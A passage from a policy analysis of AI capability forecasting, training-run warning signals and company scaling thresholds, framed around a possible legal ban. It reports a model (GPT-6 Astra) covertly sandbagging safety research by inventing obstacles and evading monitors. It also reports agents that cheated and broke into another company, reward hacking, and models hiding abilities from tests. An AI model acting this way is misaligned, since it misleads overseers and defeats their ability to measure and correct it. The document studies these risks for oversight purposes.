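Some forecasts concern a model that already exists. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that testers typically try hundreds or thousands of requests, while customers make billions a day. A model that gives out dangerous instructions once in 100,000 requests has a 99% chance of passing a test of 1,000 requests without a failure, but would fail about ten times in the first million requests from customers.

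Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore measure the probability that each request would succeed, which is almost never exactly zero, rather than only whether it did. They convert each probability p into the score −log(−log p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The line shows how the highest score rises with the logarithm of the number of requests, and extending it gives the worst case to expect among many more requests.

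The researchers tested this method on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk from the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, and overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown.

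This could narrow the part of the elicitation gap that comes from trying too few times. The forecasts assume that later requests resemble the ones in the test, but a determined attacker would try something new. A more important limitation for a ban is that the method forecasts what one model will do as people use it more, and does not extend to a larger model. It can therefore be applied only when the training run is over or well under way.

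Estimating the probability of rare outputs may help with forecasts before training, because it can reveal tiny but measurable probabilities where small models would otherwise all score zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes these estimates with less computation by steering a model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. Nobody seems to have used the rare behaviour of small models to forecast that of a large one.

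| Forecast | Fitted on | Range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss and part of a coding test, by OpenAI | Much smaller models, all with some success | 1,000 to 10,000 times the computing power | Small, except on the easiest coding problems |
| Point at which four abilities appear, by Snell and colleagues | Checkpoints with 3 billion parameters | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computing power | Under 0.1 nats |
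| Score on primary-school maths, by van Adrichem and colleagues | Models of up to 10^20 FLOP | 1,000 times the computing power | 3 points |
| Rare misuse of a finished model, by Jones and colleagues | 900 requests | 100 times as many requests | Within a factor of ten in 86% of cases |

### People and trend lines

Governments cannot usually see a company's small models, so they tend to rely on expert opinion and public trends. Both have recently predicted slower progress than occurred. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders expected slightly too much.

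Todd's own forecast was among the bolder ones. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. If a law had banned systems that score above 50%, a government relying on Todd's forecast would have expected the best systems to be well below that limit at the end of the year, but companies had already passed it by September.

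Trend lines work better when they average over many abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into one index. In September 2026 it calculated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. It reported in its 11 November newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and had beaten the trend. At the old rate, that five-point gain would have taken about four months, but Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Astra.

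An error of a couple of months is small, and much smaller than Todd's on FrontierMath. But like the loss, an index of general ability can't be used to predict when a particular skill will arrive. The rate of progress can also change. METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic in the month that Fable 5.2 came out, and no earlier trend line would have included that speed-up. If AI systems do more of the research, past trends will probably become less accurate and mostly underestimate progress.

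### How large an error could a ban tolerate?

Suppose a law bans any model that succeeds in more than 50% of attempts at a fixed replication test. A regulator uses forecasts of the success rate to decide which training runs to approve, and wants no more than a one in 20 chance that an approved model will exceed 50%. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, the forecast has to be below 50% by at least about 2.4 times the median error.

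With the median error of 4.3 points that van Adrichem and colleagues achieved, the margin is about 10 points, and the regulator could approve any run with a forecast below 39%. An ordinary scaling law has a median error of 21 points, which makes the margin 51 points, so the regulator could not approve any run, even one with a forecast of zero.

| Success rate at which the law bans a model | Median error at which no run could pass | Highest forecast the regulator could approve with a median error of 4.3 points |
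|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 20 points | About 39% |
| 20% | About 8 points | About 9% |
| 5% | About 2 points | None |

These figures are rough. Forecasts near zero tend to have smaller errors, so the bottom row is too pessimistic. But the error of 4.3 points comes from maths and exam questions, and forecasts of hacking or self-copying would presumably be less accurate. Extreme errors are also more common than a bell curve implies.

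The bottom row is still a serious problem for a ban, because a low line is often sensible. A system that succeeds in 5% of attempts and can try ten times unnoticed has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Abilities that are easy to retry therefore need a line near zero, and current forecasts aren't good enough for that. If a failed attempt would alert someone, a line at 50% might be acceptable, and forecasts might soon be good enough.

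The margin also has to cover progress during training and testing. In the hypothetical schedule of 134 days from the start of training to the last test result, the best models would gain about 5 points on Epoch's index at the old rate of progress, and about 10 at twice that rate. To allow for the faster rate, a government that set its line on such an index would have to stop approving new runs when the best existing model was still 10 points below the line. At the old rate, that would be more than eight months before any model reached it, and companies would object.

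A forecast that is too high delays a harmless model, and the company can appeal with better evidence. A forecast that is too low lets the company build a prohibited system, though checkpoint tests and signals from the training run may still give a warning. Recent forecasts by people have mostly been too low, and ordinary scaling laws have made large errors in both directions, so a cautious regulator would set a wider margin than the bell curve suggests. Some laws avoid forecasting abilities by using planned computing power as the trigger.

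The developer would usually make the forecast, since it has the small models, and it would benefit from a low number. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 suggests a partial remedy. The company recorded its predictions for the coding test before training finished, so that it could not adjust them later. It wrote that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before large training runs begin, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field". A law could require developers to file such forecasts with a regulator before training and then report the results. After a few models, the regulator would know how far off each company's forecasts tended to be and could set that company's margin accordingly.

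## Warning signals inside a training run

If a forecast made before training underestimates a model's abilities, the developer can still catch the mistake during the run. Testing checkpoints detects an ability only once the model has it, so some researchers look inside the network for structures that form earlier. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used one such structure to predict when an ability would appear, and tested the prediction rule on training runs started after the rule was fixed.

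### Continuing a repeated sequence

Howe chose a very modest ability. If "Marta Kowalski" appears early in a text and "Marta" appears again a page later, a model with the ability will predict "Kowalski" next, even if the name was nowhere in its training data.

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explained in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* how two heads in different layers let a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. A previous-token head attaches to each word a trace of the word before it, so in "Marta Kowalski", "Kowalski" carries a trace of "Marta". When "Marta" comes up again, an induction head in a later layer uses that trace to find "Kowalski" and makes the model more likely to predict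 it next. Because the induction head relies on the previous-token head, a model with only one layer cannot learn to do this.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the loss curve showed only a small bump. The researchers thought this mattered for safety because dangerous behaviour might appear just as abruptly.

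Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, saw the same order in a model with about 3 million parameters. They measured how freely the weights could change without making the predictions worse, and used plateaus in that measure to divide training into stages. Previous-token heads formed in one stage and induction heads in the next. But they drew the boundaries after training had finished, so they did not predict the stages in advance.

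For this one ability, a developer can even make a rough forecast before training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here N is the number of tokens the model has processed when induction heads form, B is the number of passages it processes between weight updates, C is the length of each passage, and T is a constant of about 570,000. Doubling B raises N by about 55%, and doubling C raises it by about 30%. The predictions correlated closely with the observed times (r = 0.986) in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, and real runs differ, so Howe wanted to forecast each run separately.

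### The experiment

Howe trained 30 two-layer models, identical except for their random starting conditions, on a simple artificial language containing repeated passages. Howe also trained 15 models that could never gain the ability. Ten of them learned from a version of the language without repetition, and five had only one layer.

These blocked runs are the best feature of the design because they let researchers measure the false-alarm rate, the share of runs that set off the alarm although the ability never arrives. Researchers who study only successful runs cannot measure it. Without this rate, a warning system's lead time (how far ahead of the ability the alarm comes) means little, because an alarm that always sounds will never miss anything.

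The alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reached 0.10. Howe counted the ability as present when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests. An advantage of 2 nats means the model gives the right word roughly seven times the probability it otherwise would.

The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, where a step is one update of the weights. Runs with earlier alarms almost always gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the training up to that point. None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm.

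Howe compared this with the loss curve, using the best threshold in hindsight. The loss curve ranked the runs equally well (0.977 again), but its median warning came only 50 steps before the ability appeared, and in the worst case the alarm came 25 steps after. The loss curve was detecting the jump as it happened. If Howe had reported only the correlation, as the original plan required, the two methods would have looked equally good.

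Howe then used half of the 30 runs to set a margin of error of 150 steps either way, and all 15 forecasts for the other half fell within it. Howe froze the rule and recorded it publicly before starting new runs under different conditions. With wider models and fewer repetitions, 10 of 10 forecasts were right. With a different artificial language, 9 of 10 were right, in line with the method's 90% target. The six blocked runs that accompanied these tests produced no false alarms.

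### The trap

Howe wrongly expected false alarms in the first experiment. The first language was too easy because each word depended only on the one before it, so a previous-token head was useful only if the text contained repetitions. Howe therefore designed a language in which the word before last also helped to predict the next one. This took three attempts. Models could not learn the first version, and the second gave them so much else to learn that the ability did not appear in time. In the third, previous-token heads were useful whether or not a model could go on to develop induction heads.

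The alarm sounded in all 10 blocked runs, which made it worthless as a warning of the ability. Real text is presumably closer to the trap than to the first language, since in English the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone.

Howe's plan for the trap included a second rule requiring two signals in the same test: the previous-token score and a slight early improvement at copying. The copying signal was also unreliable alone. It gave brief false alarms in 2 of the 10 trap runs that did gain the ability, and in the first experiment it had almost no correlation with timing (a rank correlation of −0.03). Together, the two signals caused no false alarms in the 10 blocked trap runs and ranked the other 10 perfectly by timing, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

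Across all the experiments, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when the alarm uses the right combination of signals. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a system with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9% could produce the same result.

### A proportional rule

The fixed warning of 975 steps was specific to the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, the gap between the signal and the ability grew 2.27 times, to more than 2,000 steps. Halving the amount of text per update had a similar effect.

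The signal came at a fairly constant fraction of the time the ability took to arrive, with a median of 84.3% in 80 runs across both kinds of language and all the settings. The ability therefore took about 1.19 times as long to arrive as the signal. Howe noticed this pattern only after the runs, so Howe tested it by fixing a range of 1.11 to 1.36 for this ratio in advance and then training five more models at a new learning rate. All five ratios fell inside the range, between 1.160 and 1.226. Nobody knows why the signal comes at about 84% of the time.

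If the rule held for a large training run that progressed at a steady pace, it would give forecasts like these.

| Signal appears | Expected arrival | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 12 | Day 11 to 14 |
| Day 50 | Day 59 | Day 55 to 68 |
| Day 80 | Day 95 | Day 89 to 109 |

Warning signals appear further in advance for abilities that emerge later in a training run, which helps regulators if the most dangerous abilities are also the last to emerge.

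The last row shows a problem, however. In the 134-day schedule used above, pretraining ends on day 90, so by day 95 the company would have moved on to post-training. Howe tested the rule only on models learning to predict the next item in a sequence. A clock calibrated on pretraining would probably stop working once post-training began, which is when a model is most likely to learn to operate a computer.

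### What a regulator could do in nine days

In the middle row, every test for the ability itself would come back negative from day 50 to about day 59, because the model does not have it yet. If the law prohibits that ability, a regulator that needs proof of it before intervening would have to wait until the company had broken the ban. The warning is useful only if the law lets the regulator act on the signal alone.

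With that power, the regulator could do quite a lot in nine days. On day 50 it could require the company to keep the current checkpoint, which is still legal, test new ones daily, and tighten security around the weights. It could then order a pause by day 55, the earliest date in the range. If a 90-day run costs $300 million, each idle day costs about $3 million, or less if the company can use the chips for something else. Most companies would prefer a pause to deleting a finished model.

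Nine days is too short for a formal two-week evaluation, which would fit only if the signal appeared after about day 75. A contested court hearing would probably not fit at all. The company and the regulator would therefore need to agree beforehand on which signal counts, who checks it and what happens next.

Pausing only postpones the harder decision. If the company pauses on day 55 and later resumes training unchanged, the model will presumably gain the ability after about four more days of training. To avoid this, the company could stop for good and use the model from day 55, or it could try to change the training to prevent the ability from developing.

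### Changing course during a run

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should learn to predict what training will produce, then to intervene in it, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. They criticise developers for mostly waiting until a bad behaviour appears and then patching it. Their one encouraging result on prediction comes from earlier work on memorisation, in which partly trained checkpoints of a model were better predictors of what it would finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. So for some properties, monitoring the run may work better than extrapolating from small models.

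Intervention is less developed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that would be familiar to regulators. The developer defines an acceptable range for some quantity in advance and monitors it at each checkpoint. If the quantity leaves that range, the developer changes the data or returns to an earlier checkpoint, then tests whether the change worked. They found no published system that does all of this at scale.

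Individual steps to keep a capability out of a model can work. In one experiment, researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and outsiders found it hard to add through further training. This worked much better than removing knowledge after training, which is usually shallow. But it worked because the researchers filtered the data before the run. A company that acts on day 50 of a run can filter only the data it has not yet used.

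Acting directly on a model's internal activity looks less promising. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six models of up to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family with many published checkpoints. From the earliest checkpoint examined, a simple classifier could read the answer to a task almost perfectly from a model's internal activity. The models' own outputs caught up much later, and in the largest model only at the final checkpoint. Xun then pushed the internal activity in the direction the classifier used. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this affected the model's answers no more than a random push would have. In four others it made the answers worse.

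Xun tried only the simplest form of steering, so stronger methods may do better. But the experiment shows two ways an internal signal can be of limited use to a regulator. A signal that is present from the start of every run can't show when a capability emerged, and a signal that is easy to read may not provide a way to change what the model does.

### What separates the experiment from a frontier model

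Howe acknowledges the study's limits. The experiment covers one narrow ability, and Howe knew which circuit to watch only because Olsson and colleagues had identified it four years earlier. The models were tiny, and the languages were artificial. Howe is also the sole author, and recorded the forecasts in Howe's own public code repository instead of with an independent registry. However, the paper lists the predictions that failed, including some that were central to the original plan, which makes the successes easier to believe. The work can also be repeated cheaply, since it all ran on one consumer graphics card.

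Real language models seem to build the circuit in the same order. Howe checked public checkpoints from three families, and the previous-token head came first in all of them. One model, OLMo-2, had the head after 1 billion tokens but could not yet continue a repeated sequence. But the checkpoints were too far apart to test the timing, and there was generally only one run for each set of settings.

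The warning would also have been very short in those models. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), most of the circuit is identifiable after 0.3% to 2% of training in three models of about a billion parameters. That falls within the first two days of a 90-day run, so a warning equal to 16% of the elapsed time would last about seven hours at most. A regulator would get nine days only for an ability that arrives much later, and nobody has tested whether the warning stays proportional for such an ability.

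Calibrating the warning system also takes many runs, but a company trains its largest model only once. Even runs with the same setup can develop differently. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed only in their random choices. Most of the 50 runs developed very similarly, but performance dropped suddenly in two of the ten runs at the largest size. Statistics on the weights in those two runs had begun to look abnormal long before their scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final performance until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps were complete, or about day 76 of a 90-day run.

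Those two models did worse than expected, which is a commercial problem, not a legal one. A regulator would worry about a run that does unexpectedly better. The repeated-sequence task studied by Baherwani and colleagues is more like that case. Some small models learned it early and others never did. The researchers confirmed that attention patterns were limiting the ability. When they copied the patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability. A lawyer might ask whether that earlier checkpoint could "easily be modified to exhibit" the ability, in the words of Sanders and Casar's summary. But the researchers could modify it this way only because they already had the later checkpoint.

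Changes in training methods are probably the most serious obstacle. Howe also studied grokking, in which a small model memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. In 466 runs, the forecaster that was best at avoiding false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under familiar conditions, but it failed when Howe changed how the models learned. A simpler signal survived the change but was prone to false alarms. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a further test showed that it was mostly detecting Howe's own changes to the training. Companies change their methods with every generation, so they would need to recalibrate any alarm each time, and they would have the least data for the first model of each generation.

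### Is there a precursor for self-improvement or replication?

Nobody seems to know of a signal during training that warns of self-replication. Howe accepts that most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for better ways to predict when abilities that could lead to a loss of control might emerge. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism and then look for its beginnings in old checkpoints. Doing this for self-replication would require a model that can already replicate, and its checkpoints. Both now exist, at least for copying to a machine that somebody supplies, but probably only the developers have the checkpoints.

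Researchers would probably not find a single circuit for self-copying. To copy itself, a model has to find its files, move them, install missing software and recover from mistakes, and ordinary programming uses all these skills. Any circuit behind one of them would probably form in every good coding model, just as previous-token heads formed in every blocked run in the trap language. Hacking poses the same problem, since Anthropic regards Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a by-product of better coding and reasoning.

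Calibration would be awkward too. To set the margin of error, Howe needed 15 runs that gained the ability. To do the same for self-replication, a government would have to let somebody train a series of models that can copy themselves, which the ban is supposed to prevent. The blocked runs would also be hard to build, because removing everything that teaches a model to copy itself would probably remove much of what teaches it to program.

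A law that named one circuit as the warning signal might also miss an ability that develops without that circuit. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, researchers stopped training models on words that an induction head could have predicted. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and the usual abrupt change disappeared. They still learned to use the surrounding text for tasks whose answers did not appear in it, an ability that many researchers had linked to induction heads. A company that had to pause training when one circuit appeared would have a reason to suppress that circuit, and its model could then gain the prohibited ability without triggering the pause.

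Internal signals may be more useful for spotting bad conduct in post-training. Barez and colleagues describe a forecaster for reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what its developers want. The forecaster used signals such as how uncertain the scoring system was and how far the model had drifted from its starting point. Given two stretches of training, only one of which led to reward hacking, it would pick out that one about 82% of the time. This is well short of Howe's accuracy, but reward hacking is closer to the problem OpenAI had in July, when agents that had learned to cheat broke into another company.

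A cheap next step toward replication would be to train a dozen small open models until some of them can do a harmless task with several stages, such as setting up a working web server on an unfamiliar machine. Researchers could then check whether anything inside those models changed before they learned the task, and whether the same change occurred in the models that never learned it.

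## Self-improvement: Anthropic's thresholds, checks and waiting period

Nobody yet has a reliable internal signal for the abilities that legislators want to ban, so a developer that wants to stop before reaching one has to rely on test scores and leave a margin for error. Anthropic has been trying to do this since September 2023, when it became the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It has since published eight more versions. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The policy did not require it to stop training.

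### How the threshold changed

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule or safeguard takes effect. The first version of Anthropic's policy had one for autonomous replication but none for AI research. Anthropic added a research threshold in October 2024 and divided it into two levels in March 2025. At the lower level, a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. At the higher level, it could dramatically speed up the growth of "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Tripling computing power and making algorithms three times as efficient, for example, increases effective compute ninefold.

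A tester could at least try to check the lower level by giving a model the work of a new recruit. The current policy, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has no equivalent. The company can meet the policy's threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, probably because of automation.

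For the second route, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. It compares the rate both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest progress it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly explain a large part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, double the rate means 81-fold growth in one year, the same as two normal years (9 × 9).

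The July version also covers the case where good ideas are getting harder to find and AI tools only make up for the resulting slowdown. The company would then be moving much faster than it could without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway improvement. A regulator might well disagree, since the company would depend on AI just as heavily as if its progress had sped up. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

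Nobody can test a checkpoint for the second route, because it describes a whole company's output over several years. Anthropic began with a property of a model and now largely measures the results of an activity.

### When tests are due

Anthropic originally promised to run a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold since the last round, even in the middle of a training run, and after every three months of improvements in post-training and tools. If a planned model needed ten times the effective compute of the last one tested, it would reach the fourfold mark 40% of the way through, or around day 36 of a 90-day pretraining run. The tests were also supposed to leave a sixfold safety buffer, so that they would give warning well before a model reached the threshold.

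Anthropic's record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists where the company fell short in the first year. The latest round of tests finished three days late, which hardly matters. But the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because the company's methods could not give confident predictions. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, since abilities were growing fairly smoothly with scale. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold rule but dropped the fixed buffer and extended the three months to six, saying that staff had been rushing from one round to the next with no time to improve their methods.

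Version 3.4 has no fourfold rule and no other test tied to a point in the training run. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the 134-day schedule used above, a company that made this determination when the tests finished would have until day 164 to publish the analysis. By then, the model could have been working on its successor for six weeks.

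Anthropic does more than this in practice. For example, it conducted a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before using the model internally. But a company can drop a practice without announcing it.

### When the company cannot rule the threshold out

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required it to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so doubt counted against the company. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the threshold or the stronger safeguards were already in place. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would also monitor the next model's abilities during pretraining and pause training if they caught up with those of the model it could not yet protect. This duty applied during development and came closer to a preventive rule than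 any other company policy covered here.

The duty depended on ruling the threshold out. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. That month's risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that its argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and that the argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial speed-up well before full automation.

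Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It recommends that any company that meets the research threshold make a strong argument that users, staff, people who steal the AI, and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' conduct systematically, and publish its findings for outside review.

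Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The most likely situation is a third one, in which several companies are a few months apart and at least one of them is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

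Its reason is that if careful developers stop, the careless ones will set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about this than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both points seem right. The company's argument also supports legislation fairly well, since a law that bound every developer would remove the reason for the exception.

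### OpenAI's category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 makes AI self-improvement one of three tracked categories. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude that a model can do this if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it enables OpenAI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to keep up that pace for several months.

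At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had worked out what they should be. On paper, then, OpenAI has a development duty of the kind Anthropic gave up, but it starts at a fivefold speed-up, whereas Anthropic's threshold is twofold. The speed test is also retrospective. OpenAI's example of a fifth of the time is about four weeks per generation, so by the time the speed-up had lasted several months, the company would have built three or more generations of models that it arguably should not have built. The test for a research agent could give an earlier answer, though only about a model that already exists.

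### The safety buffer

A developer can avoid crossing a line unknowingly if it stops some way short. Suppose a law bans any model that can complete AI research tasks that would take a human expert 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. A developer tests a checkpoint and finds that it can manage tasks of M hours. Its true ability may be higher, because the testers did not draw everything out, so the developer multiplies by an elicitation gap G. The model will also improve before the next test, by a factor R. The developer can safely go on training only while

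M × G × R < 1,000

With a gap of 2 and growth of 3, M has to stay below 1,000 ÷ 6, so training must stop when the model tests at 167 hours. Testing twice as often would raise that limit to 289 hours, because ability that triples over the full interval grows by the square root of 3, or about 1.73, over half of it.

| Elicitation gap | Growth before the next test | Training stops at |
|---|---|---|
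| 2 | 3 | 167 hours |
| 2 | 1.73 (tests twice as often) | 289 hours |
| 2 | 1.32 (tests four times as often) | 380 hours |
| 1 | 3 | 333 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 83 hours |

More frequent testing has diminishing returns. With a gap of 2, even a developer that tested continuously would have to stop at 500 hours, so beyond a certain point improving the tests helps more than running them more often.

Growth by a factor of 3 is not an extreme assumption. METR (2026) cites its original finding that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 over six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024. If progress is now twice as fast, the factor is about 3.3.

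Ability may rise much faster within a single training run, in which case the time a test takes also matters. If ability tripled every 30 days and training continued during each two-week test, the developer could not act on the next result until 44 days after the current checkpoint. Ability would grow about fivefold in that time, so the stopping point would fall to 100 hours. Pausing training during each test would restore it to 167 hours. At the earlier figure of $3 million per idle day, each pause would cost about $42 million, so faster tests would be worth developing.

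By the same calculation, Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, with a test at every fourfold increase, left a factor of only 1.5 for any capability the testers failed to elicit. A buffer of this size would not cover a jump as sudden as the one in Mythos Preview's ability to write attacks.

With a buffer this wide, if the law's line were at 1,000 hours and the best model on sale tested at 200, nobody could lawfully train another model as good. The legislature would have to accept that result or raise the line.

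### Why a test can miss what a model can do

The gap of 2 in the example is a guess, and developers have little evidence for a better one. Some of the gap comes from poor testing. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or take the best of several attempts.

A test can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. In June, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them related to AI research, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and partly on a little extra information from Anthropic. That judgement may well be right, but a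 regulator would have no value of M to use in the formula above.

Better scaffolding can give a model new abilities after it has been tested, so Anthropic's 2024 rule required new tests after six months of such improvements, even if the company had not trained a larger model.

Models may also deliberately underperform on tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its argument, that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes.

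OpenAI has since published the best evidence so far of a model holding back in real work. On 4 November it reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it described the work as safety research. The model did not admit to holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly did not detect the underperformance. Some of the work involved teaching models to evade monitors, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases.

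These were research tasks, not threshold tests. But testing whether a model can help build a more powerful AI might raise the same doubts. If the ratio carried over, the task description alone would account for a gap of 1.6. A developer that had allowed for a gap of 2 would then have a factor of only 1.25 left for weak prompting, better scaffolding and everything else.

The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap, so a developer that estimated G from its last model would have set it too low. The gap in Astra grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that a checkpoint from the end of pretraining would give a more accurate result, though the checkpoint would also be less capable. Testers could probably reduce the problem by training a copy of the model on the test tasks themselves, since a model rewarded only for success has less opportunity to hold back. This takes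 time and can make the copy more dangerous than the original.

METR's October review of the risk report shows how much can depend on such measurements. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

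A safety argument based on models' limited ability gets weaker with every model, and it fails early if the models are hiding some of their ability. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic based its November announcement that it had met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document the company filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened.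 On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible, and the words "or expect" in the policy allow a company to act before the evidence is complete. Benchmarks show a faster trend only after the research behind it is done. A law could use the same wording, since a ban that applied once a developer expected to cross the line would take effect earlier than one that applied only after a test.

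The approach is weak because outsiders cannot check what the company expects. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions included the forecasts for future models. Anthropic also did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

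Even the acceleration that has already happened is hard to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 around METR's estimate of a doubling. The top of the range is 1.5 times the central estimate, so a company that wanted to be reasonably sure of staying below a doubling would have to stop when its estimate reached about 1.3.

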